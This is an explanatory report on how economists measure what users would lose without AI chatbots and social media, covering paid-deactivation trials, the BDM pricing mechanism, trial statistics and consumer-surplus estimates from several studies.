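# Measuring dependence on AI assistants with paid-deactivation trials

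## Deactivation trials, dependence and attachment explained

A deactivation trial is an experiment that randomly assigns users of a service to go without it for a set time, usually in exchange for payment. Researchers run these trials to learn what users would lose without the service, which is hard to find out by watching them use it. In a large 2018 trial, described in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

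### What usage figures leave open

Someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot may find it very useful, may use it mostly out of habit, or may want to stop and keep failing. The provider's logs look the same in each case.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the provider to a party host who notices an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may have eaten them without meaning to and hope the host moves the bowl. Their model, built for feeds of posts and videos, splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self takes the next item with probability p, whatever the forward-looking self wants. On average, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items that the forward-looking self wanted,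 plus p/(1 − p) items after that self wanted to stop.

Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. In this example, a wanted item is worth 2, an unwanted item is worth nothing, and the time each item takes counts as a loss of 1. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the average session has 11 items, ten of them wanted, for a net gain of 9. The company then changes the product, and the average session grows to 19 items. The net gain falls to 1 if the content became more compulsive (p = 0.9), but rises to 17 if it became more worthwhile (q of about 0.94). A longer chat is ambiguous in the same way, although a conversation is not a feed.

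### The steps of a trial

Researchers who run a deactivation trial typically do the following:

1. They recruit people who already use the service, preferably without revealing the topic. The advertisement for the Facebook trial mentioned only internet browsing, so that people with strong feelings about Facebook would not sign up in unusual numbers.
2. They measure everyone before anything changes, asking about use, mood, social life, work and whatever else the trial is about.
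3. They randomize. Often they first sort people into blocks, such as heavy and light users, and draw lots within each block, so that the two groups start out alike.
4. They pay one group to abstain. The payment can be a flat rate ($40 a week in the AI trial), or the researchers can first ask each person to name a price. In both trials the control group also gave up the service, but only for a day. Both groups thus went through the chore of switching off, and control members had less reason to feel left out and quit.
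5. They verify the abstinence. Allcott and his coauthors checked whether each participant's Facebook profile page was still live. Zhao's team had participants install a browser extension that blocked AI sites, and looked for new messages in their ChatGPT accounts.
6. They measure everyone again with the same questions. Some trials also send short daily surveys along the way.
7. They follow up some weeks after the payments stop, to see whether people have gone back to their old level of use.

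A simpler experiment would give a chatbot to people who have never had one. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a trial can only show effects on new adopters, and that people who do not use AI are becoming scarce. Removing a chatbot also does not simply reverse the effects of adopting it. A new user has not yet built routines around the tool, lost track of which colleague to ask, or lost any skills by relying on it. Someone who has used it for two years may have stopped asking colleagues and stopped practising, and two weeks without it will not necessarily undo that. Predicting what would happen if a provider shut a chatbot down requires knowing the effect of removal.

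Even then, the results apply only to people who accepted the payment. The main Facebook comparison covered users who would stay off the site for less than $102, and the AI trial took only people who would accept its weekly rate, so the users with the most to lose may never have entered. Those who did enter knew when they would get the service back, while someone facing a permanent shutdown has no such date.

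### Companions, work assistants and five kinds of loss

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A work assistant is a chatbot or coding tool that someone uses mainly to get tasks done. One ChatGPT account can serve as both, because the distinction depends on how it is used. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) cites a scale, the LLM-D12, that makes a similar distinction between task-oriented "instrumental" dependency and emotional "relational" dependency.

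Dependence here means the loss that a person or organization suffers when the AI goes away. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, uses the word more narrowly, for routine, functional use. It treats overreliance (trusting a system beyond its abilities) and addiction as separate things. Overreliance is not dependence in the sense used here, because the harm comes from using the AI, as when a programmer ships faulty AI-written code without reading it.

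The loss has five parts: value, habit, self-control problems, emotional attachment and lost skill. Two hypothetical users help distinguish them, a woman who talks to a companion character most evenings and a programmer who keeps a coding assistant open all day.

Value is what the AI gives users that they would still want on reflection. Both the woman and the programmer would have good reasons to miss the AI. She works nights and likes to have a conversation at four in the morning, when her friends are asleep. He gets tests for his code in five minutes instead of an afternoon.

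Habit formation means that using something now increases the desire to use it later. A person might open an app in bed because they did so the night before, or ask an assistant a question before realizing they know which page of the documentation has the answer. Habit is not necessarily harmful. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, note that it can reflect learning or investment, and a programmer who has become good at instructing an assistant will naturally use it more.

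A person has a self-control problem when they use something more than they would have chosen in advance. For example, someone may intend to stop chatting with an AI assistant at eleven and still be typing at one, or resolve on Monday to write first drafts unaided and give up by lunch. The questionnaire by de Souza Santos and colleagues includes an item about planning to rely less on such tools and failing to follow through. Economists call the combination of habit formation and self-control problems "addiction", since overuse today increases the urge to use tomorrow.

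Attachment is an emotional bond to a particular AI character or model, which a substitute does not satisfy. If the company replaced the woman's character with one just as witty and patient, she would still grieve. The programmer's attachment is probably weaker, but he misses a retired model's manner even though its successor writes better code. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate conversations with the chatbot Claude, scoring attachment separately from reliance. Their sample phrase for severe attachment is "I don't know who I am without you". The reliance ratings depend on how well the user copes when the AI is unavailable, and the published summary of the levels does not mention hours of use.

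Lost skill is ability that has faded through disuse. After a year with a character that never takes offence, the woman finds it harder to raise a sore subject with her sister. The programmer can no longer track down a memory error that he would have found alone three years ago. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), young adults who answered a questionnaire described losing skills in this way.

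Lost skill is easy to confuse with the assistant's value, because either one makes the programmer slower when the assistant is down. Suppose he fixed five bugs a day before he had the assistant, fixes eight with it, and fixes four during an outage. He fixes four fewer bugs a day during the outage, three because he is without the assistant's help and one because he has lost skill. A researcher who only takes the assistant away can measure the total drop but can't separate the two causes. For that she needs his record from before he adopted the assistant, or a comparison with similar programmers who never adopted it.

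Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowering. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That seems right as long as GPS works, but the lost skill matters a good deal to someone asking whether society could do without GPS for a month.

### Why a high price does not show addiction

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. A high WTA can reflect usefulness rather than addiction, as it would for a washing machine. If the assistant saves the programmer five hours a week and he values an hour at $50, he should ask for about $250 a week to go without it, even if he has no trouble closing it every Friday evening.

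The price people ask to deactivate can also miss a problem. Someone who uses an AI companion and keeps breaking her own bedtime rule might accept very little to stay away, because she would welcome the help. Another user might break the same rule and still ask for a large sum. *Digital addiction* notes that people can use a product more than they would like and "still derive substantial value from it".

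Prices are also a weak measure of benefit because people who name one have to predict what life without the product would be like. Under projection bias, they choose as if their present tastes will not change, even when they could predict that they will. A habitual user may therefore overestimate how much she will miss the chatbot in her third week without it. Allcott and colleagues argue that if users do not understand how a service forms habits or makes them unhappy, their stated prices will overstate its benefit to them. They also cite experiments in which the way people were asked changed their answers considerably. For evidence of addiction, economists therefore look at whether people ask for less money after a spell of abstinence, whether they still use the product less once the payments end, and whether they will pay for a tool that limits their own use.

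Questionnaires have the same ambiguity. The software survey includes an item on how often people felt restless or uneasy when they could not use a language model at work. A programmer with a deadline could truthfully answer "very often" just because the model is valuable for the work. Milton and colleagues warn that applying criteria from substance-use disorders can make ordinary chatbot use look like a pathology. Dependence on companions is also harder to judge because nobody knows how much emotional support from an AI is too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* sets no limit on intensity and examines the conversations for use that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing.

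### How to read the results

Trials measure loneliness, mood and social life on scales with different units, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread around the average. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of −0.1 means that abstaining lowered loneliness by one point on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, a difference few people would notice in a friend. For comparison, psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy improve well-being by between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, judging by a benchmark in Allcott and colleagues' Facebook paper.

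A 95 percent confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval from −0.05 to 0.25 includes zero, so the data are consistent with no effect, but equally consistent with an effect of 0.2. With n people in each group and a single measurement, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/n) standard deviations to either side of the estimate. For 300 people per group that is 0.16, so the interval could include zero even if the true effect were 0.1. Researchers can narrow the interval by using each person's answers from before the trial.

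Some participants will cheat. Researchers still compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they complied, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. People who cannot stay away probably differ from those who can, so dropping the cheaters would leave two groups that are no longer alike. Keeping them dilutes the measured effect. If only 80 percent of the abstaining group abstains and the overall effect is 0.08, the effect on those who complied is about 0.08/0.8 = 0.10, provided that being assigned to abstain did not change the cheaters' outcomes and that nobody in the control group abstained.

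Dropout does more damage, since people who leave supply no final answers. Unequal dropout between the arms of a trial, called differential attrition, can bias the result. Suppose abstinence has no effect, and each arm has 100 people with an average loneliness score of 50. In each arm, 20 very lonely people score 80 and the other 80 people score 42.5. If the 20 lonely people leave the abstaining arm because they cannot bear to be without their companion, its average falls to 42.5, and abstinence appears to have reduced loneliness by 7.5 points. The bias can run the other way when people leave the control arm because they are not getting the larger payment. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but do not rule out bias, because different kinds of people may be leaving each arm.

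### Controllability

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. This report uses the word more broadly, to mean the ability of users, employers, providers and governments to pause, change or withdraw an AI system without losing more than they would accept. For example, even a shutdown command that works perfectly is of little use to a hospital that can no longer treat patients without the system.

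## What Facebook users asked to be paid to quit

Before their Facebook trial, Allcott and colleagues had to find out how much each of 2,743 users would want to be paid to stay off the site for four weeks. If they had paid whatever people asked for, someone willing to accept $80 would have had an incentive to ask for $120. Economists avoid this problem by having people name a price and then setting the payment by chance.

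### Why it pays to name the true price

The usual method is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism, which three economists published in 1964. It has four steps:

1. A computer generates an offer and keeps it hidden.
2. The participant states the smallest amount she would accept.
3. If the offer is above her stated price, she gives up the service and receives the full offer, not the price she named.
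4. If the offer is below her stated price, she keeps the service and receives nothing.

Her answer determines whether there is a deal, but not how much she gets. Suppose four weeks of Facebook are worth $80 to her. If she states $120 and the offer is $100, there is no deal, and she misses a gain of $20. If she states $60 and the offer is $70, she has to quit for $70 and loses $10. If she had stated $80, she would have accepted the $100 offer and avoided the $70 one. No other answer would leave her better off, whatever the offer.

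However, a person loses little by slightly misstating her price. Suppose the offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $170. A wrong answer matters only if the offer lands between her stated price s and her true price v, and then she loses half the gap on average. Her expected loss is therefore (s − v)²/340, or $4.71 for saying $120 and $1.18 for saying $60. Someone with only a rough idea of her own price has little reason to think harder about it.

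Allcott and colleagues also used the mechanism to randomize. About a third of participants got an offer of $102, nearly all the others got an offer of $0, and 0.2 percent got a random offer between $0 and $170. The researchers did not reveal these odds, so participants had reason to answer as if any offer were possible. They chose $102 because a pilot had shown that many people would name exactly $100. Among the 61 percent of users whose price was below $102, the offer alone determined who left Facebook.

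The answers leave out the nuisance of switching the account off, since everyone had to do that for a day anyway.

### From a median of $100 to a total of $31 billion

The median price was $100 and the mean was $180, after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble US Facebook users and capped answers at $1,000. The mean is higher because almost a fifth of participants asked for more than $500. Their answers account for about half or more of the unweighted mean, which was $203.

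Consumer surplus is the value users get from a service beyond what they pay for it. Facebook is free, so the standard calculation counts the whole willingness to accept (WTA) as surplus. Multiplying the $180 WTA by an estimated 172 million US users gives a surplus of $31 billion for four weeks.

That total depends heavily on the people who named the largest sums, and the trial could not test their answers because no offer went above $170. Nobody knows whether a person who asked for $600 would have turned down $500. Each price is also for quitting while the user's friends stay on Facebook, which would not be the case if all 172 million users left. Multiplying the total by 13 would not give a year's value, because the price people put on a day without Facebook varies with the length of the break.

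### Asking again after four weeks away

The researchers asked participants three times how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook. On October 11, 2018, participants named their price for weeks 1 to 4. They then learned their offer, and so knew whether they would spend the next month off Facebook, and immediately named a price for weeks 5 to 8. On November 8, after the first four weeks, they named a price for weeks 5 to 8 again. Participants knew that each of their two answers about those weeks had an even chance of being the one that counted.

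Between October and November the control group's price for weeks 5 to 8 rose. Some people explained that they were less willing to deactivate over Thanksgiving, which they may not have thought about in October. The treatment group faced the same holiday, but its price fell. Subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes the effect of the time of year. For example, with invented averages, if the control group's price rose from $80 to $85, the treatment group's would also have risen by $5 without the deactivation. If it instead fell from $100 to $91, four weeks away lowered it by $14. The actual estimates were $14 and $18, depending on how the researchers capped extreme answers, and they put the fall at up to 14 percent.

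The percentage is the treatment group's average among people who had asked for less than $102 at the start. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a drop in the median from $100 to about $86, but Allcott and colleagues do not report the $86 median. Their $100 figure covers all users, including those who asked for too much to be included in the comparison.

The drop in what users asked to be paid has several possible explanations. People may have learned that evenings without Facebook were better than they had expected. The habit of checking the site may have faded. They may also have shown projection bias in October, using how much they wanted Facebook at the time to predict how much they would want it in November.

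The order of the questions helps narrow this down. When people in the treatment group first priced weeks 5 to 8, they already knew they would have been off Facebook for a month by then. Anyone who understood their own habit would have allowed for it to fade in their first answer and had no reason to change that answer later. The 14 percent change therefore reflects only what people failed to foresee. It would not include the effect of a strong habit that users fully understood, and the trial cannot separate learning from projection bias.

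The true effect may be smaller than 14 percent. The treatment group asked for much more for weeks 5 to 8 than it had for weeks 1 to 4. Some members said that eight weeks away would be much harder to arrange than four, but their comments also suggest that the $102 offer had influenced what they considered a reasonable price. If that influence wore off by November, prices would have dropped even if nobody had changed their mind about Facebook.

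Taking 14 percent off $31 billion still leaves about $27 billion, assuming that the users who asked for the most would have lowered their prices by the same proportion. About 80 percent of the treatment group said that deactivation had been good for them, and the group's well-being had improved slightly, so Sunstein asks why people would demand money for another month of it. He suggests that they may have stuck close to their earlier figure, or may not have connected a small improvement in mood with leaving Facebook. They may also care enough about things that questions about happiness miss, such as following the news and keeping in touch with family, to accept a little more anxiety. The price would be reasonable under the last explanation but a mistake under the first two.

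### Other estimates

Meta, which owns Facebook, took part in a much larger experiment in 2022. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues made each of 53,083 users in 13 countries a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, ranging from $5 to $100, to go without Facebook for a month. Fewer people refuse as the offers rise, and the median price is the offer that half of them would refuse. Participants find this easier than naming a price, but researchers need many more participants because each answer shows only whether that person's price is above or below the offer.

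The study tested whether advertising makes Facebook less valuable to its users. Since 2013, the company has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5 percent of users. The median price for quitting was $31.95 among people without ads and $31.04 among people with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta during the research.

The median for US users was $49, almost the same as the $48 Brynjolfsson and Collis found in earlier choice experiments, but about half of Allcott and colleagues' $100. Differences in recruitment probably explain part of the gap. Allcott's team recruited through Facebook ads and excluded anyone who used the site for 15 minutes a day or less, while Meta could invite a broader range of users. People may also ask for less if they doubt that anyone will enforce the deal. Allcott and colleagues point out that in the earlier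 choice experiments, only one of the ten people picked to deactivate gave the researchers permission to check.

The Meta team followed up by emailing 381 people who had said yes in the survey. Only 170 accepted the real offer, and 113 completed the month. Some of the others may have missed the email or given up on the deactivation procedure, but some had probably underestimated how much they would want Facebook, which suggests that the team's figure may be too low.

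In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) used auctions instead. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid, so, as in the BDM mechanism, the winner's own bid did not set the payment. In one auction, 122 people on a college campus asked for an average of $38.83 to give up Facebook for a week, but the median was $15. A single bid of $1,500 added about $12 to the average.

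In other auctions, people bid the amount they would accept to give up Facebook for a year, and the average bid exceeded $1,000 in all three samples. The medians were between $100 and $200, at most about twice what Allcott's typical participant wanted for four weeks. The researchers left out people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000, including 43 of the 133 students. If all 43 placed a high value on Facebook, the student median would be $600 instead of $200.

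Answers also depend on whether people are asked to pay for access or to accept money for giving it up. In 2018 Sunstein asked some Facebook users how much they would pay for a month of access, and others how much they would want for giving it up. The median willingness to pay (WTP) was $1, and the median willingness to accept (WTA) was $59. In a larger national survey, the medians for Facebook users were $5 and $99.

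Some gap is normal, since people tend to demand about twice as much for a coffee mug they own as they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. A twentyfold gap needs another explanation. Sunstein suspects that many people were protesting the idea of paying for something that had always been free. Others may see social media as what he calls a "Wasting Time Good", which they use but do not think is worth buying. A question about paying also reminds people of what else they could do with the money. In *Valuing Facebook* (2019), he adds that high WTA answers may also be a protest.

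WTA is the more relevant measure of how much users would lose if the service were withdrawn, because they already have it. But Sunstein's surveys involved no real payments. The $49 from Meta's US sample is probably a better guide than his $99, because respondents who said yes could receive a real offer.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) provide more recent figures in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*. Late in 2023, they asked US users which of a list of payments they would accept to go a month without a platform. One in a hundred respondents could receive a real payment. The average was $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X.

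| Source | Participants | Method | Time without Facebook | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | 2,743 US users | BDM | 4 weeks | $100 | $180 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 53,083 users in 13 countries | Single offer | 1 month | $31–32 (US: $49) | – |
| Aral and colleagues | US users | List of payments | 1 month | – | $101 |
| Sunstein | US users, national survey | Question without real money | 1 month | $99 | $96 |
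| Corrigan and colleagues | Three US samples | Auction | 1 year | $100–200 | $1,139–2,076 |

### What if everyone left?

All these prices are for quitting while everyone else stays. That matters for a social network because a user who quits loses contact with the people still on it. Aral and colleagues estimate that users' own connections account for between 8 percent (on X) and 24 percent (on Facebook) of a platform's value. Other people's use can also raise the price by making life worse for anyone who stays away.

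On a hypothetical campus, all 1,000 students use an app. Each is $20 worse off than if the app did not exist, because they spend their evenings comparing themselves with one another. A student who quits alone is $70 worse off, because she also stops hearing about parties. Each student therefore demands the difference, $50, to leave alone, but would pay $20 for everyone to leave. A researcher who asks them one at a time will conclude that the app provides $50,000 of consumer surplus, even though shutting it down would make the students $20,000 better off. No student can bring this about by quitting alone, which would leave her another $50 worse off.

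Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among US college students, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in their main samples. They asked for three valuations, each covering four weeks:

- To deactivate alone, users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.
- If the researchers were also asking all other participating students at their university to deactivate, they wanted $39 and $37.
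- If one student could decide for all participants, herself included, users would on average pay $24 to have everyone off TikTok and $6 to have everyone off Instagram.

In the third valuation, users first chose between deactivating everyone's account and leaving things as they were, with no payment for either choice. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users chose deactivation. The median Instagram user wanted about $10 to agree to deactivate everyone's account, so the negative average came from a minority who strongly wanted the platform gone. Users most often said they stayed on the platforms for fear of missing out.

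Students might have given the same answers because they disliked technology companies or wanted their classmates to look at their phones less. To test this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, where one person's use does little harm to people who don't use them. On average, students wanted a substantial payment to agree to shut the map apps down for everyone.

The sample was probably skewed toward people who valued the platforms less. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed.

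The campus-wide deactivation also never happened. It required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and no university reached that number. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions, which made the deactivation sound likely, bordered on deception. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of it happening at about 45 percent on average, so many took the question seriously, but they were still predicting what a month without the platform would be like.

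The ranking also changed when the question was about a world without each platform. Such a world was preferred by 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users, although TikTok had been the less popular of the two when the question was about their own campus. The experiments are good evidence that many users would like a platform to disappear, but the exact shares and dollar amounts are less certain.

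The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can raise demand by making life harder for people who do not use its product, and that regulators should pay attention to features that do this. Work assistants could create a similar trap if people used them mainly for fear of falling behind colleagues who do. The price each employee asked for giving up the assistant would then overstate what they would lose if the whole office gave it up. The social media experiments cannot show whether this happens with work assistants.

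A general shutdown also changes the value of the alternatives. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, when TikTok faced a US ban on January 19, 2025. Less than two weeks before that date, they recruited 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27, who on average put the chance of a ban at 46 percent. Each participant named a price for giving up one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) for four weeks under each of three conditions: TikTok stays available, the participant alone gives up TikTok, or the government bans it for everyone. The researchers told participants that one in ten of them would take part in a real deactivation, under whichever rules applied after January 19.

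The study used the BDM mechanism, and the researchers excluded the 15 percent of people who failed a question testing whether they understood it. The researchers also relied mainly on whether each person's price rose or fell between situations, since the direction of change is less sensitive to errors than the dollar amounts.

Compared with no ban, a TikTok ban for everyone raised the average price of giving up Instagram by $21, YouTube by $23 and Snapchat by $8. When participants imagined leaving TikTok on their own, the price rose by only about $7 for Instagram and $11 for YouTube, and hardly changed for Snapchat. Snapchat is mainly a messaging app, so it is a poor replacement for TikTok while a user's friends are still there, but becomes more useful if they all have to leave. An experiment that paid people to leave TikTok one at a time would not have shown this, and could have led a regulator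 to conclude that Snapchat was not a substitute.

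## What chatbot users say they would need to be paid

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans who use AI chatbots whether they would give them up for a month for money. They estimate that in March 2026, half of users would have done it for about $11, but the average amount users wanted was $124.50. The offers were hypothetical, and the average depends heavily on people who turned down the highest offer.

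### One question and seven offers

Each respondent saw one amount, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. They answered yes or no to whether they would accept it to go without ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and similar tools for a month, starting the next morning.

The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and set quotas so that the sample matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They kept 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. They excluded people who had never used generative AI but included those who had tried it once or twice, who made up 15 percent of the 2026 sample.

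| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper gives the 2025 median as about $3.40 in its abstract and results table but as $2.27 in two places in the text, and it doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which figure is correct, the median rose either threefold or fivefold in eight months.

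The last row of the table is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12. The number of users comes from a separate survey of AI adoption, and the total depends heavily on it. In an earlier calculation, Collis used the same $98 with 82.3 million users and got $97 billion. He and Brynjolfsson published that figure for 2024 in a newspaper article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes.

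Higher valuations account for $31 billion of the $56 billion increase between the two surveys, and growth in the number of users accounts for $19 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from both, because the new users also had the higher valuations. A third survey, in July 2026, put the surplus at $183 billion, but according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

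### How yes-or-no answers become a median and a mean

No respondent named a price, so the researchers had to infer the prices from how the share of yes answers rose with the offer. They fitted a logit curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1:

Share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α sets how willing people are to accept $1, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises as the offer grows. The paper does not report either number, but α = −1.00 and β = 0.41 reproduce both the median and the mean for 2026. With these values, 27 percent of users would accept $1 to give up AI for a month, 49 percent would accept $10, and 71 percent would accept $100.

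At the median the share is one half, so α + β ln p = 0, which gives p = e^(−α/β), or about $11.50.

The mean price is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer. If 29 percent would refuse $100, then 29 percent have a price above $100, and the dollar from $100 to $101 adds about 29 cents to the mean. Adding up these amounts from $0 to $500 gives about $125. The researchers' highest offer was $500, so they count anyone who would refuse it as wanting exactly $500.

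The mean is more than ten times the median because very large demands raise the mean much more than the median. Of the people who saw the $500 offer, 12 percent refused it. Counted at $500 each, they add $60 to the mean, almost half of its value. The median would be the same if they had all wanted $50.

### What happens if the cap moves

The researchers call the $500 cap conservative, since some users may want more. The same curve shows how much the choice matters:

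| Highest price counted | Mean for one month | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the paper's choice) | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | $322 | $446 billion |

The mean grows without limit as the cap rises. For large offers, the share of users who refuse an offer p falls roughly in proportion to 1/p^β, and the area under this curve is infinite if β is 1 or less. With β = 0.41, each doubling of the cap eventually raises the mean by about half.

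The same curve implies that almost 1 percent of users would refuse $1 million to go a month without AI. This is hard to believe, so the curve does not show that chatbots are infinitely valuable. The survey has no data on prices above $500, so the rows for $1,000 and $2,000 depend entirely on the assumed formula.

The curve also fits poorly at the top of the survey's range, implying that 17 to 18 percent of users would refuse $500, when only 12 percent did. A steeper curve with the same median that matches the 12 percent figure (β of about 0.53) has a mean of about $100, which lowers the yearly surplus to about $138 billion. The reported total could therefore be too high even with the cap at $500.

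The median does not depend on the cap, but it is less precise than it looks, because acceptance rises so slowly with price that a small change in the answers changes it a lot. If an additional 5 percent of users had said no at every price, the median would have been about $19. This sensitivity helps explain how the median could more than triple while the mean rose by only 27 percent. The safest conclusion is probably that a typical user would have accepted between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars, and that a minority wanted hundreds.

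### Who asks for more

How often people use AI is the strongest predictor of how much they ask for. After adjusting for other survey characteristics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the median amount is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Using AI at work and being male each add about $9. Asian respondents wanted about $19 more than white respondents. Older people also asked for somewhat more, although they are less likely than young people to pay for AI.

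A heavy user's higher price could reflect usefulness, habit or both, and a single survey cannot separate them. The price given by someone who uses AI for work also leaves out the part of the loss that would fall on the employer. A programmer on a fixed salary might accept $50 to work without his AI assistant for a month even if the delay cost his company thousands.

Having a paid subscription adds only about $3 to the payment users ask for, which seems low for people who already spend money on AI. This may be partly because subscribers who give up AI can also cancel their subscriptions. If the assistant is worth $60 a month to a subscriber and costs her $20, she should ask for $40.

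Using several AI tools made no difference to the payment people said they would need, once the researchers adjusted for how often they used AI and what they used it for. Whether they used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude made no difference either. The researchers suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user, so a second one adds little to the first. If so, most users would need far less money to give up one chatbot than to give up all of them.

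The survey did not test this directly, because respondents were not asked to price the loss of a single tool while keeping the rest. The main text of the paper has the question as giving up "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix has "any AI tool", which some respondents may have taken to mean just one.

Payment records give better evidence of substitution. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analyzed card transactions by 174 million US consumers. They found that customers' preferences for a particular provider were much weaker than their taste for AI in general, and that they switched more often around major model releases. A year later, 20 to 45 percent of a provider's paying customers were still paying. Some of those who left may have gone back to a free version instead of a competitor, so low retention alone does not prove that the services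 are interchangeable.

These are averages, and they say little about users with an attachment to one character or model.

### Why the prices may be wrong

Respondents who said yes did not have to give anything up, and those who said no did not lose any money, which can distort the answers in both directions. The median may be too low because people can accept $1 knowing that nobody will block their account. It may be too high if some people refuse $500 to express enthusiasm for AI or because they do not take the offer seriously. For Facebook, Sunstein's hypothetical question produced a median about twice as high as an experiment in which some respondents received real offers, but the bias may be different for chatbots.

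Careless answers also raise the mean. If a tenth of respondents had answered by flipping a coin, half of them would have refused, so random refusals would make up 5 percent of all answers at every price. Over a range of $500, that adds $25 to the average, regardless of what those people really think. Nearly everyone passed the survey's attention check, but each person gave only one answer, so a careless refusal looks the same as a considered one.

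Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias is probably present in each survey, so the change in reported amounts over time is more informative than the amounts themselves. That is reasonable if the bias stayed constant, but it may have changed, because by 2026 more respondents knew from experience what a month without AI would involve.

A month without AI is also easier to work around than a year. Someone can postpone a job application or ask a colleague for help with a spreadsheet for a month, but may not be able to do so for a year. The researchers acknowledge that the price of a year could be more than 12 times the price of a month, so their estimate of the yearly surplus may be too low. It could also be too high, because people may find other ways of working and miss AI less over time.

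The sample may contain too many enthusiasts, since people who answer online surveys are likely to be comfortable with technology. A quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, but Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9 percent of US consumers were paying one of four major AI providers in April 2026. If a little over half of adults use AI, that is about 5 percent of users. The survey also counted subscriptions to other providers and those paid for by an employer, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Subscribers wanted only slightly more than other users, but if the sample also has too many people who use AI every day, the mean is too high.

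### Bids that participants thought were real

Economists can get more careful answers by attaching consequences to them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, came close to doing this in an experiment with 530 people from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. After each round of conversations, they bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each version.

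The instructions described the BDM mechanism, except that participants were buyers instead of sellers and the researchers' cost of providing the model replaced the random offer.

The researchers did not provide any subscriptions. They explained afterwards that technical and ethical constraints prevented them from doing so, and they describe the bids as hypothetical. Participants did not know this when they bid, so if they believed the instructions, they had more reason to be careful than people answering an ordinary survey.

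The mean bid was $2.96 a week and the median was $2.50, and 18 percent of bids were zero. The mean and median are close partly because nobody could bid more than $10. The median comes to about $11 a month, coincidentally almost the same as the median WTA in the US survey. The US respondents were pricing the loss of every AI tool they had, while these participants were pricing an additional chatbot that they could do without, and could still use ChatGPT for free.

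Participants bid less when they understood the BDM mechanism better. The researchers gave them two examples and asked what the buyer would pay in each. Each correct answer was associated with bids about $0.50 a week lower, a large difference when the average bid is $2.96. Anyone using the mechanism with chatbot users would have to explain it well or exclude people who misunderstand it.

Participants bid $0.43 a week more for a version trained on their own past preferences than for the standard model, and $0.33 more for one trained on everyone's preferences, so most of the premium had little to do with personalization. Both versions gave longer answers, flattered users more and behaved more like a friend. People may therefore have bid more for pleasant conversation rather than better help, in which case the premium wouldn't be a good measure of usefulness.

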